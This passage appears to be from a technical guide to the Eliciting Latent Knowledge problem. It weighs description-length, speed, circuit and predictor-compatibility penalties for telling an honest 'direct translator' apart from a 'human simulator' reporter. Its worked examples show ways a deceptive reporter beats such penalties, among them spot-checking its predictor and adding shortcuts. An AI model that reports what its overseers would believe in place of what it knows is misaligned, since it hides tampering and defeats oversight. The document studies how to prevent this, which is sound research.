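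The choice of gates still matters in close cases. Suppose one model uses 3,000 AND gates and another uses 4,000 NAND gates, which output the opposite of AND. The first model is larger if both are translated gate by gate into NAND, because it then needs 6,000 gates, but the second is larger if both are translated into AND, OR and NOT, because it then needs 8,000. A judge should therefore not choose between models whose gate counts differ by less than a small factor.

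Hubinger likes circuit size because it doesn't require choosing how to weigh program length against running time. Running time alone can't serve as a prior over programs. Infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, since one can always add code that never runs, and if they all had the same weight the total would be infinite. The prior therefore has to penalize length too, and someone has to choose how heavily. The number of gates, by contrast, is already a kind of description length. If each gate takes two inputs from the circuit's n input wires or the other gates, writing down a circuit of G gates takes about 2G log₂(n + G) bits. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 gates, that is about 22 bits per gate.

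That still amounts to a particular exchange rate. Compare a short program that repeats one operation a million times with a table of a million one-bit entries:

| Model | Program length | Program steps | Size of the obvious circuit | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 200 bits | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Table | about 1,000,000 bits | about 20 | about 1,000,000 | about 20 |

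A circuit can't reuse a gate, so the loop needs a new copy of its gates for each pass, and the table needs gates to select among its entries. The two models therefore have roughly the same circuit size, although description length strongly favours the loop and depth strongly favours the table. Very roughly, circuit size gives equal weight to a step of computation and a bit of storage, which would mean c = 1 in the earlier example. Hubinger saw no clear reason why this balance should favour honest models, and no strong reason why it shouldn't. Later work applied a circuit prior directly to honest reporting.

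### What the penalty in the code measures

The sample code that Christiano and colleagues gave for their penalties uses none of these ideal measures. It measures complexity by the squared norm of the reporter's weights (the sum of their squares) and computation time by the clock time the reporter takes to answer. Christiano and colleagues thought the same counterexample would defeat essentially every version of a complexity penalty, whatever its details. But a judge who has to compare two particular reporters needs to know which quantity the penalty measures.

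A network's squared norm can differ greatly from its description length. A network with a single weight of 1,000 has a squared norm of a million but takes only a few dozen bits to write down. A network with a million weights, each randomly set to 0.001 or −0.001, has a squared norm of 1 but takes about a million bits. In many networks, multiplying the weights going into a layer by ten and dividing those coming out by ten also changes the norm without changing the function the network computes.

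In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, so a perfect solution exists. Training that penalised the size of the weights, or used no penalty, pushed networks away from the perfect solutions, while a penalty on description length did not. So even if a breaker shows that the human simulator has a shorter description, weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, may not favour it.

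Measured time has a different defect. An ordinary network performs the same operations whatever its weights are, so both reporters take equally long and receive the same penalty, just as they have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it computes. In practice, they would calculate the time from the architecture and the input, since gradient descent can't adjust weights to reduce a clock reading. The parameters would control computing time in a design that lets the reporter stop early. The builder should specify the design, because without one a speed penalty can't favor either reporter.

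### Why a time penalty needs a simplicity term

If speed favours the translator, a builder may want to make c as large as possible. Hubinger objects that a strong enough penalty on time selects a lookup table, which stores the training answers and is useless for any other question.

In the example above, suppose there are a million training questions, and a table needs 100 bits for each and 100 steps to find an answer. Its cost is 100,000,000 + 100c, against 50,000 + 10,000c for the translator. The table has the lower cost once c exceeds about 10,100, so the builder can choose any c between 0.03 and 10,100 and the translator will have the lowest cost. But the breaker can narrow this range by making the translator longer. If the translator is about 99 million bits long, with the same running time, either the simulator or the table has a lower cost at every c. More training questions make the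 table longer and widen the range again.

So the penalty must still depend partly on length, and Hubinger stresses that a fast translator might then need too many bits to win.

A commenter replied that a depth penalty does not always favor a lookup table. A circuit that looks up one of n entries needs a depth of about log n, but a circuit can report the last bit of the input at constant depth, so for that task the general rule is faster than the table. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are very unlikely to be that shallow. This seems right for the SmartVault, where the translator has to find the diamond among a huge number of points.

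The commenter also proposed a "realizable-speed" prior, which accounts for the size of the hardware. Wires take up space and signals take time to travel along them, so a giant table is slow because its entries are far apart. In three dimensions, the time to reach any of n entries grows at least as fast as the cube root of n. For a table of 10¹² entries, that means a distance of about 10,000 units, although the depth in gates is only about 40. Hubinger thought this measure was basically the same as circuit size. The commenter disagreed because circuit size would favour a circuit ten times as deep if it saved a single gate, while the hardware measure would typically favour the shallow one. Nobody in the exchange worked out which of the two reporters the new measure would favour.

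### Whether fast models generalise badly

A fast program can fit the training data but fail on other inputs, and a lookup table is an extreme case. Hubinger's example is a box of bouncing spheres. During training, most spheres collide only with their neighbours. The shortest program applies one collision rule to every pair of spheres, while a faster program checks only neighbours. With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs, but if each sphere has ten neighbours, only 5,000 need checking. Both programs fit the training data, but the faster one fails when the spheres start to mix. A model can also save time by writing out a loop's steps as many times as training required, but it then fails on a case that needs one more pass.

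Hubinger also replies that a training set with enough mixing would rule out the shortcut, and that a reasonable balance of speed and simplicity may do well enough. He adds that the comparison with a perfect simplicity prior is unfair, because nobody can implement one competitively. The point about mixing does not help much with the reporter, though, because the builder's difficulty is that people cannot label the tampering that would separate a good rule from a shortcut.

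Another objection draws on double descent, a pattern seen in real networks. As researchers train larger networks on the same data, performance on new data improves, then declines, and is worst around the size at which a network first fits the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, it improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is therefore around the size that performs worst on new data.

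Hubinger's reply is to measure depth instead. Studies of how performance scales with size found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth do about equally well, so penalising depth need not hurt performance. A commenter went further and argued that double descent is not about speed at all, because the experiments vary the width of the network, and networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. That last claim is true if the hardware computes a whole layer at once, but not if speed means total work, because doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications.

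The double descent objection therefore applies to circuit size and mostly not to depth. But a lookup table has low depth, so a builder who switches to depth to avoid the objection has to explain what will stop the reporter from memorising its answers. A builder who keeps circuit size has to explain why the smallest circuit would generalise.

Physics also seems to fit a simplicity prior better than a speed prior. Hubinger notes that the central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on a page, while quantum systems are notoriously slow to simulate. Schmidhuber had instead used the speed prior to predict, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, that apparently random events, such as the moment a neutron decays, follow a short and fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. He admitted that there was no evidence for this and suggested that nobody had looked systematically. Hubinger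 thought a speed prior might work well for predicting larger things such as people, because evolution favours brains that save energy.

### Programs are not networks

The commenter who disputed the point about double descent also made the more basic criticism that priors over programs, whether they favour short programs or fast ones, are almost always a poor guide to what large, randomly initialised networks will do. In the commenter's view, the prior that matters most is how likely a function is under the random initial weights. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, gradient descent may form no new features, so the network can use only the circuits it started with. A short or fast circuit that is very unlikely to be there at the start would then have almost no effect on the output.

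Real networks are finite and do learn features, so the limit does not settle what a trained reporter would look like. Still, the criticism is serious for anyone who argues that ordinary training will find the human simulator because it is a shorter program. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also warns that it is unclear how these notions carry over from Turing machines and circuits to neural networks.

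How much this matters in a round depends on how the players use the prior. If the builder adds an explicit penalty, both players can calculate the penalty for each reporter, and the remaining question is whether gradient descent finds the one with the lower penalty. If either player appeals to what training does by default, a count of bits or steps on an imaginary machine is only an analogy, and the claim needs support from measurements of trained networks.

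## Ruling by description length

Christiano and colleagues first looked for a useful penalty in description length, which they call complexity. A recent theorem gives builders a reason to consider more than a reporter's answers.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but the developers never observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. Even if the developers judge every training answer correctly, the system may learn to give whatever answer they would judge to be true instead of its own best guess. The theorem leaves open whether a strategy that also depends on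 the system's structure, such as a penalty on length, would do better.

### Why the translator looks shorter

The human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including the relationships between concepts. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The translator doesn't need to include the fact that thieves carry things off, because the predictor has already computed what the thief does.

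The invented figures from earlier sections show where the difference comes from. Suppose the human's model has 100 yes-or-no nodes, each depending on three others. Each node takes about 20 bits to name those three, plus 160 bits to give a 20-bit probability for each of the eight combinations of their values. The whole net therefore takes 18,000 bits. The inference method and extracting the observations add 2,000, so the simulator takes 20,000. If the predictor is small and each concept takes 50 bits to define, the translator needs only 5,000.

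The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. If "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" involves four concepts, a translator for that question alone needs 200 bits. The simulator shrinks much less, because what a person concludes about the diamond depends on their beliefs about cameras, thieves and fakes. The breaker can delete any part of the human's model that never affects the answer, but most of the model probably has to stay.

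Christiano and colleagues suggested that even a reporter that answers only one question could be of some use to builders, who could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow ones they already trust.

### The large predictor

The breaker responds by making the predictor very big. The simulator's three parts don't have to grow with it, because they depend on how people think and what they see. The translator's definitions may have to grow, and Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious limit to their length.

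Their example is a reporter that outputs the number of people in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the reporter has to identify which bodies are people. If the predictor represents the room as molecules, the reporter also has to identify bodies from arrangements of molecules. Representing the room as atoms, and then as fields, would add further layers, and each layer plausibly makes the definition of a person longer.

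With m concepts at b bits each, the translator is longer than the simulator when m × b exceeds 20,000. Each definition must therefore exceed 200 bits for the general reporter, which has 100 concepts, and 5,000 bits for the reporter with four. Training one reporter per question thus forces the breaker to describe a much stranger predictor. This helps if the goal is to handle likely cases, but it doesn't meet the worst-case standard unless the builder can show that definitions never get that long.

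### The same argument in the Game of Life

The idea of layers is vague, so Christiano and colleagues worked through a small world with exact rules, John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

The predictor in this world has learned the rules. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the cells, discards those that conflict with the sensor readings, and forecasts from the rest.

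The people see far less than this, only the numbers of live cells in areas of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. An object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally. An object of type E has size 13 and moves along a row or column at twice the speed. They call anything unfamiliar "active" if it keeps changing and "stable" if it doesn't. They also have rules about where objects come from, such as that active matter emits a D on 2 per cent of steps.

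Every question asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator works out the counts people would see in each history, runs the human's inference on them, and reports the resulting probability. If an unfamiliar pattern produces the same counts as a D, the simulator reports a D but the translator doesn't.

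Christiano and colleagues assumed that the remaining steps, such as checking whether a pattern is present, have short descriptions. The comparison then depends mainly on the lengths of the translator's table of cell patterns and the simulator's rules for how objects behave. As objects get larger, the table grows in proportion to the number of cells in a pattern. The rules grow more slowly, since an object with a million cells can still simply move diagonally at a steady speed.

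To find a crossover, suppose there are five types of object, each filling a box of n cells. The table needs one bit per cell. The human's rules include a size and a speed for each type, and each of these ten numbers takes about log₂ n bits. With invented amounts for everything else, the lengths are:

Translator: 500 + 5n

Simulator: 3,000 + 10 log₂ n

| Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Shorter |
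|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 3,046 | Translator |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,066 | Translator |
| 518 | 3,090 | 3,090 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 5,500 | 3,100 | Simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,500 | 3,199 | Simulator |

Different amounts would move the crossover, but linear growth always overtakes logarithmic growth eventually. Running times in this world show a similar pattern. The predictor's rules are the same in every row, and the translator gets longer only because people's objects consist of more cells. A translator can therefore be very long even when the laws of its world fit in three sentences.

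### Whether large patterns compress

A builder can object that the table doesn't have to list every cell. A large pattern may consist of repeated parts, or result from running a small pattern for a thousand steps. Counting cells therefore gives the breaker only an upper limit on the description length.

For most patterns, that limit is close to the true length. A box of n cells has 2ⁿ possible patterns, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions are n − 10 bits or shorter, so fewer than one pattern in 500 has a description that short.

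But most random patterns soon break up, and people would be unlikely to have a name for something that lasts only a few steps. The breaker needs patterns that are both irregular and durable. It can build them from two-by-two squares of live cells, which never change as long as at least two dead cells separate each square from the next. The breaker divides the box into plots of four by four cells and either puts a square in the top left corner of each plot or leaves the plot empty. Every such arrangement is stable, and most take about one bit per plot to describe, or n/16 bits in all. With five such objects, the crossover moves from 518 cells to about 8,400. Compression shortens the translator, but its length still grows in proportion to n.

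The breaker also has to explain why the translator needs the exact arrangement. If "a still object with 400 live cells" picks out the right thing in every relevant history, the translator can use that phrase and stay short. The breaker could then add look-alikes with 400 live cells that break up differently when something hits them, so that people have a reason to tell them apart. Adding them makes the simulator somewhat longer too, and the breaker should count those bits.

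### Whether the world is complex enough

Christiano and colleagues conceded that their example with layers of physics was not particularly realistic. The layers also can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The resulting limit on the translator's length helps the builder only if it is low. If no translator needed more than 15,000 bits, the translator would always be shorter than a 20,000-bit simulator. A limit of fifty million bits would not change the ruling, and nobody has calculated what the limit is.

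A mismatch about physics may also be one of the easier ones to handle. Christiano and colleagues thought that if an AI system modelled the world in terms of unfamiliar particles, scientists would have an unusually good chance of keeping up by tracking how those particles make up familiar things. They also thought the right penalties would probably pick out the translation fairly easily.

They described two other kinds of mismatch that the breaker can use. A predictor might work at a higher level than people do, making long-term forecasts from principles about memes and sociology without referring to what any individual wants or believes. Or its workings might be too messy to divide into levels, with rules about how to reason mixed with beliefs about particular objects. The messy case worried them most. The large language models of the time contained some structures that people could recognise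 and many that they couldn't. They thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for such models.

The messy case is harder to judge than the Game of Life because nobody can write down the two description lengths. A breaker who relies on the messy case should at least explain why the definition of one ordinary concept, such as "diamond", would become long.

After the attempts to improve the training data, the "human" in the human simulator has learned as much as AI assistants can teach. A builder who uses more computation for the predictor can usually use more for the assistants too, so the human's model may grow along with the predictor and make the simulator longer. If the human's model grows as fast as the predictor, the simulator may never become the shorter reporter.

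The breaker can reply that what people can learn by doing science may have a maximum description length, however much help they get. The breaker can also reply that if the assistants share their weights with the predictor, a reporter may be able to find the new knowledge there instead of storing its own copy. Neither reply is certain to be right, so the judge should ask how long the improved human model is in the breaker's test case.

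### When the predictor already models people

A predictor that forecasts what cameras will show has to forecast people, so it must contain some model of how they think. With a penalty on the reporter's length, this makes honesty harder to train. Suppose the 18,000-bit human net is already in the predictor, and a reporter needs 500 bits to locate it. With the 2,000 bits for inference and extraction, the simulator now takes 2,500 bits. That is half the length of the translator for a small predictor, so the breaker no longer needs a large predictor for the simulator to be shorter.

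Christiano had earlier treated this kind of borrowing as the main danger, and it is also implicit in Yudkowsky's strawberry example. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless kept it out of their main counterexamples. If the builder stops the reporter from borrowing, the reporter can still carry its own human model. This takes 20,000 bits, so in the world where the translator takes 50,000 bits, the simulator is still shorter. To rule it out, the builder needs to exploit some difference other than simplicity. The same remedy should work about as well against a simulator that borrows, because the two simulators behave alike in most other respects.

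The simulator with its own human model is also a more general counterexample, because it applies even to predictors that don't model people. If a builder answers only the version that borrows the predictor's human model, the judge should let the breaker resubmit with the human model included and its bits counted.

### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

Christiano and colleagues also looked for a penalty that would turn the translator's length into an advantage. A translator interprets the nodes of one particular predictor. To find out whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If someone rearranges the predictor so that those nodes mean something else, the translator's answers become gibberish. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it keeps giving sensible answers after almost any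 change to the rest of the predictor.

This suggests adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with. "Works well" means roughly that a person who sees the predicted footage finds the reporter's answers plausible. The total penalty is then

ℓ(R) + log₂ N(R)

where ℓ(R) is the reporter's length in bits and N(R) is the number of predictors it fits.

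The sum has a natural meaning apart from its use in catching the simulator. It is the length of a description of the reporter and the predictor together. Suppose it takes a million bits to write down a predictor, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible ones. Anyone who already has the reporter can narrow these down to the N(R) that fit it, and then needs only log₂ N(R) more bits to identify the real one. The translator's bits do "double duty", as Christiano and colleagues put it, because they define the reporter and help describe the predictor.

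Suppose 45,000 of the translator's 50,000 bits narrow down the predictor, but only 500 of the simulator's bits do, by specifying where the video and actions are.

| | Own length | log₂ of compatible predictors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 50,000 | 955,000 | 1,005,000 |
| Human simulator | 20,000 | 999,500 | 1,019,500 |

The simulator is 30,000 bits shorter, but the translator now has the lower penalty. The translator adds 5,000 bits to the million that the predictor needs anyway, while the simulator adds 19,500. A larger predictor can lengthen the translator by any amount without changing this result, provided the extra bits also describe the predictor.

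For the penalty on running time, the builder had to choose an exchange rate between steps and bits. For this penalty, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the rate between the two terms must be 1. If the second term counted only half, the totals in the example would be 527,500 for the translator and 519,750 for the simulator, so the simulator would again be selected. If it counted double, any reporter could lower its penalty by memorising irrelevant details of the predictor, since each memorised bit would add one to the penalty and remove two.

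### Estimating the number of predictors

Nobody can count 2^955,000 predictors, so the sample code measures how hard it is to find one that fits. It works as follows:

1. Take a predictor and let it imagine what happens after some sequence of actions. Ask the reporter a question about the imagined scene, and have a person grade the answer against the imagined footage. Bad grades mean that the predictor and the reporter are inconsistent.
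2. Give each predictor a cost, which is its inconsistency with the reporter plus the squared norm of its weights.
3. Starting from the real predictor, use gradient descent to look for another predictor with the lowest possible cost.
4. Subtract the cost of that alternative from the cost of the real predictor, and add the squared norm of the reporter's own weights. The result is the penalty.

If a reporter fits many predictors, some of them are probably simple, so the search finds a simple one and the penalty is high. Suppose the real predictor has complexity 100 with either reporter. The simplest predictor that fits the simulator has complexity 10, and the simulator's norm is 20, so its penalty is (100 − 10) + 20 = 110. The simplest predictor that fits the translator has complexity 60, and the translator's norm is 50, so its penalty is (100 − 60) + 50 = 90.

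Running this search at every training step would be slow, so Christiano and colleagues proposed training the alternative predictor alongside the real one and reusing it throughout. They also noticed that a reporter might learn to make the search difficult. If gradient descent gets stuck and finds no simple alternative, the penalty stays low however many predictors the reporter fits. A working version would need to measure how much the reporter helps compress each step of the predictor's training, instead of relying on the search's final result.

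A weak consistency test could also admit a very simple predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. All its predicted footage would show a diamond on a pedestal, and either reporter would describe that footage correctly. Both reporters would then have the same simple alternative, and the penalty would no longer reward the translator for being specific. The grader would therefore also have to check probabilities across many scenes, because such a predictor assigns almost every event far too low a probability.

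### A simulator that checks its predictor

Even with a perfect count of description length, the breaker can still propose a human simulator that contains a description of the expected predictor. Before answering a question, this simulator compares a random part of the actual predictor with the description. It answers as an ordinary human simulator would if they match, and gives a nonsensical answer otherwise.

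This reporter works well with exactly one predictor, so the second term of its penalty is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. The checks need very little computation. If someone alters one part in a hundred of the predictor, a single check will probably miss the change, but there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of 300 questions will get a nonsensical answer.

What it does need is room for the description. For a predictor with no short description, this cancels the benefit, because the reporter has to store nearly a million bits. But a predictor can be huge and still have a short description. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a low-level model of physics, with an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Suppose those laws take 3,000 bits and the check itself takes 100. To be fair to the builder, the translator should be allowed the same trick:

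| Reporter | Total, predictor with no short description | Total, predictor with 3,000 bits of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,005,000 | 1,005,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,019,500 | 1,019,500 |
| Spot-checking translator | 1,005,100 | 53,100 |
| Spot-checking simulator | 1,019,600 | 23,100 |

If the laws have no short description, the ordinary translator has the lowest total description length. If they do have one, the spot-checking simulator's total is about 30,000 bits lower than the translator's, which is its full original advantage in length. The translator's 50,000 bits can also help describe the laws, but this saves little when the laws take only 3,000 bits to describe.

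So the breaker needs a predictor with short laws and a long translation, and the Game of Life shows that a predictor can have both. Christiano and colleagues still saw significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they considered typical. A later fix from the Alignment Research Center's prize contest also penalised reporters that would be easy to adapt to other predictors, but it too had a counterexample.

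### The cost of the starting conditions

The builder also objects that physical laws describe how atoms move but not where they are. To forecast footage of a room, the predictor also needs a probability distribution over initial conditions that gives a high probability to arrangements of atoms that make up human beings. That distribution includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology. A predictor of our world might therefore never be as simple as 3,000 bits of laws.

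Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work. Both reporters contain a full account of how people answer questions, so both help equally to describe the human part of the predictor. If that part takes 15,000 bits and each reporter saves all of them, the simulator still has a 30,000-bit advantage. Any difference in savings has to come from the rest of the predictor.

Definitions of diamonds and other objects might make the spot-checking simulator longer than the translator. Suppose the predictor can give rooms with diamonds a high probability only by specifying which arrangements of atoms are diamonds, and that this and similar facts about other objects take 40,000 bits. The translator already contains those definitions, but the simulator would have to store them. The simulator's total would rise from 23,100 to 63,100 bits, and the translator would have the shorter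 description, at 53,100 bits.

The breaker can then move to a predictor that starts from a much simpler past and lets diamonds form and people evolve under its laws. Christiano and colleagues mentioned that people could evolve this way, and suggested that this belongs with cases where the predictor runs its own learning process, which they had set aside for later work. They did not consider the question completely settled. A breaker who submits the spot-checking simulator should therefore say how the predictor represents its starting conditions, and count those bits for both reporters.

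### Defining a concept by a few facts

For predictors with short descriptions, Christiano and colleagues also suggested compressing the translator. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. A full definition of "diamond" would be very long, but the reporter could store a few facts instead: diamonds are some rare configuration of quarks, occur in the earth's mantle, and are hard and sparkly. A search would then fill in the definition by finding a configuration that fits those facts and people's other beliefs about diamonds.

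If 100 bits of facts were enough for each of the 100 concepts, the translator would need about 10,000 bits plus the instructions for the search, however large the predictor was. The simulator would still need 20,000 bits, because it has to include every relationship in the human's model.

However, the search may find a human simulator instead of the real definition, because the simulator's answers also agree with what people believe about diamonds. The stored facts would have to exclude the simulator and still be short. Christiano and colleagues thought machine learning might be a good way to find such facts if any exist, but they didn't know whether any did.

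## Ruling by running time

A reporter that takes many bits to describe may still answer quickly. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to look it up, while the human simulator has to run inference over the human's whole model to answer a single question. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the reporter for the time it takes, or capping that time. They found a counterexample to this approach too, but it left them with "much more hope" than the earlier ones, because a clever enough set of training questions might defeat the counterexample.

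### Why a large predictor is not enough

The breaker can start by making the predictor bigger, as it did to defeat the penalty on length. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a long time even at one step per node. The Alignment Research Center later made this assumption more precise by supposing that each node of the human's model depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's nodes. The translator's running time then grows in proportion to the size of the predictor. If the simulator's running time stays the same, the simulator eventually becomes the faster reporter.

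But the simulator's time stays the same only if it can do exact inference in the human's model, and no realistic reporter can. Exact inference may mean weighing every combination of the unknown facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. The simulator in the counterexamples does the best inference it can in the time available, so on hard questions it needs more time to match the translator's answers.

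The predictor also has to solve hard inference problems to forecast the footage. The penalty doesn't count that work in the reporter's running time, and the translator can reuse the results. A bigger predictor solves harder problems, so the time the translator saves may grow along with the time it spends reading nodes.

### The easy-inference counterexample

The breaker answers that the training questions may never require hard inference. If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, a person can answer at once, and so can a simulation of that person. The simulator's running time on the training set is then fixed, so the translator will be slower than the simulator if the predictor is large enough.

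Suppose the translator reads one in a thousand of the predictor's nodes, at one step per node, and the simulator needs a million steps for an easy question. On a hard question, the simulator repeats that inference for every combination of 20 unknown facts. These numbers are invented, but the first row matches the running times used earlier.

| Nodes in the predictor | Translator | Simulator, easy question | Simulator, hard question |
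|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 10⁴ steps | 10⁶ steps | about 10¹² steps |
| 10⁹ | 10⁶ steps | 10⁶ steps | about 10¹² steps |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ steps | 10⁶ steps | about 10¹² steps |

If every question is easy, the simulator is faster than the translator once the predictor has more than a billion nodes. If some are hard, the comparison depends on average running time. With 10¹³ nodes, the translator is faster on average as long as more than about one question in a hundred is hard.

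The breaker can enlarge the predictor again. With 10¹⁶ nodes, the translator takes 10¹³ steps and is slower than the simulator even if every question is hard. The builder then needs only slightly harder questions. Each extra unknown fact doubles the simulator's work, so ten more facts make up for a predictor a thousand times larger.

Someone still has to come up with these questions. In the SmartVault, the operator could exploit one of the camera's hundred software flaws. If each flaw leaves its own trace, the simulator needs only a hundred checks, or 10⁸ steps, and is still faster than the translator for the predictor with 10¹³ nodes. If the operator combines three flaws whose traces show up only together, the simulator has to check 161,700 combinations. That takes about 1.6 × 10¹¹ steps, so the translator is now faster.

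When the Alignment Research Center listed the features of a hard test case for its prize contest, it assumed that a human questioner can't think of questions that force the simulator into hard inference. It left open whether someone designing the training method could find a way to generate them. A judge should therefore ask the builder for a specific method. Showing that hard inference problems exist isn't enough, since they may never appear in training.

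### Running time in the Game of Life

The Game of Life world shows what the breaker assumes about people. Both reporters repeat their work for every history of cells that the predictor considers possible, so the number of those histories doesn't affect which is faster. For each history of cells, the translator looks for a pattern of cells, and the simulator compares the visible counts with the histories of objects that people can imagine.

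Christiano and colleagues assumed that the smaller steps, such as finding the pattern that goes with an object's name, take very little computation. The translator has to match every cell in the pattern, so its time grows in proportion to the number of cells. They also assumed that people with larger objects make correspondingly coarser observations, so the simulator's time grows more slowly than the number of cells.

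To put numbers on this, suppose each object fills n cells and people consider 1,000 possible histories of objects. The number of counts stays the same as objects grow, but the counts have more digits, so each comparison takes 10 + log₂ n steps. For one history of cells, the running times are:

Translator: 200 + n

Simulator: 1,000 × (10 + log₂ n)

| Cells per object | Translator (steps) | Simulator (steps) | Faster |
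|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 225 | 14,644 | Translator |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 19,966 | Translator |
| 24,373 | 24,573 | 24,573 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,200 | 29,932 | Simulator |

A builder might object that the translator can stop at the first cell that doesn't match, which often happens after a few cells when the object is absent. If the object is present in one history out of ten, the translator's average time is closer to 200 + n/10, and the crossover rises to about 279,000 cells. The simulator is still faster beyond that point.

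The assumption about coarser observations matters less than it seems. If people kept counting live cells in areas of 1,000 by 1,000, a larger object would cover more areas, but the simulator would have only one more count to compare for every million cells the translator has to match. Even if the simulator compared each count with 1,000 histories of objects, its running time would grow roughly a thousandth as fast as the translator's.

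The number of histories people must consider matters much more. With a billion histories instead of a thousand, the simulator would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps for objects of a million cells, and the translator would be much faster. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts are enough to produce a billion histories. The breaker's case therefore depends on human inference being easy in this world as well.

### What the builder has to show

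To win on speed, the builder has to show three things about the training set:

1. It contains enough questions that would force the human simulator into hard inference.
2. The direct translator gets those questions right, and the simulator can't match it without a long computation.
3. Direct translation is the cheapest way to save that time.

An encrypted message meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the operator writes a message, encrypts it with a 128-bit key and holds the result up to the camera. The operator knows the message, so the label is correct. The simulator would have to try up to 3 × 10³⁸ keys to recover it. The predictor can't break the cipher either, so the translator has nothing to look up. Both reporters guess and get the same loss. Christiano and colleagues used encryption to show that exact inference is impossible in general, then pointed out that both reporters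 could fail in such a case.

A weaker cipher would suit the builder better. A 40-bit key has about 10¹² possible values, and a predictor that runs 10¹⁵ steps for each forecast could try them all. The search must also improve its forecasts, so suppose a lamp in the vault lights up if the message has an even number of letters. The predictor then needs the message to forecast the lamp, but an observer can learn very little about the message from the lamp alone. The translator can look up the message, while the simulator has to repeat the search because it takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor.

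This satisfies the first two conditions, but the breaker can still attack the third with a hybrid reporter. The hybrid looks up the decrypted message, gives it to the simulated human, and reports what that person would conclude. Even if the diamond's location depends on the message, the hybrid answers correctly without translating anything about diamonds. But it still fails on tampering that no human understands, as the original simulator does.

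So the builder needs questions on which the translator beats both the plain human simulator and simulators that reuse a few useful results from the predictor. This is easier if the hard questions depend on many different parts of the predictor, since a reporter that reuses results from all of them is already doing much of the translation.

### Paying for speed in bits

Evan Hubinger thinks the argument fails at the third condition. Even if the translator is faster, the extra speed has to outweigh the extra description length, and the translator has to offer a better tradeoff between the two than every other way of speeding up the reporter. *Musings on the Speed Prior* also calls the argument "very fragile" because it assumes that inference in the human's model is too hard to get right on the training set.

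For the predictor with 10⁷ nodes, suppose the builder penalizes running time by one bit for every ten steps. The breaker adds a shortcut to the simulator, a stored list of the conclusions that people draw about common scenes. The list takes 5,000 bits and cuts the simulator's average running time by 90%.

| Reporter | Length (bits) | Average steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |
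| Human simulator with shortcut | 25,000 | 100,000 | 35,000 |
| Direct translator | 50,000 | 10,000 | 51,000 |

The translator scores much better than the plain simulator but worse than the one with the shortcut. It takes 90,000 fewer steps than the simulator with the shortcut but needs 25,000 more bits, so it scores better only if the penalty per step is more than about 0.28 bits. If the breaker picks a predictor whose translator needs 500,000 bits, the penalty has to be more than about 5.3 bits per step.

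If the builder keeps raising the rate, they will eventually select a lookup table. Hubinger found many terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none worked without a simplicity term. None of them is a full solution in a worst case where the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator.

But a shortcut that gives wrong answers on hard training questions would raise the simulator's loss, and the judge should count that increase as well as the bits and steps.

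### Which facts the predictor knows

The encrypted message also raises a question about knowledge. If a message is recoverable in principle but nobody has the time to recover it, does a reporter that fails to give it count as dishonest? Abram Demski took up this problem in 2022. If honest translation could need unlimited computation, no practical training process could be relied on to find it, so Demski looked for a limit on what an honest reporter has to report. The result was three levels of difficulty:

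- **Level 3, probabilistic knowledge.** The reporter has to report everything that follows, with any amount of computation, from the predictor's internal state. If the predictor knows how someone has arranged a row of dominoes, the reporter has to know how they will fall.
- **Level 2, accessible knowledge.** The reporter has to report only what a computationally close version of the predictor could report. Someone who owns a book describing a sorting method knows the method in this sense, but someone who owns an encrypted copy doesn't.
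- **Level 1, knowledge of knowledge.** The predictor also has to know that it knows. Someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but makes all the predictions a chemist would make, has the chemist's knowledge at level 2 and not at level 1.

Encryption is a problem for the honest reporter only at level 3. At level 2, a translator that can't supply the message lacks knowledge of it, so the judge shouldn't count the missing answer against the builder.

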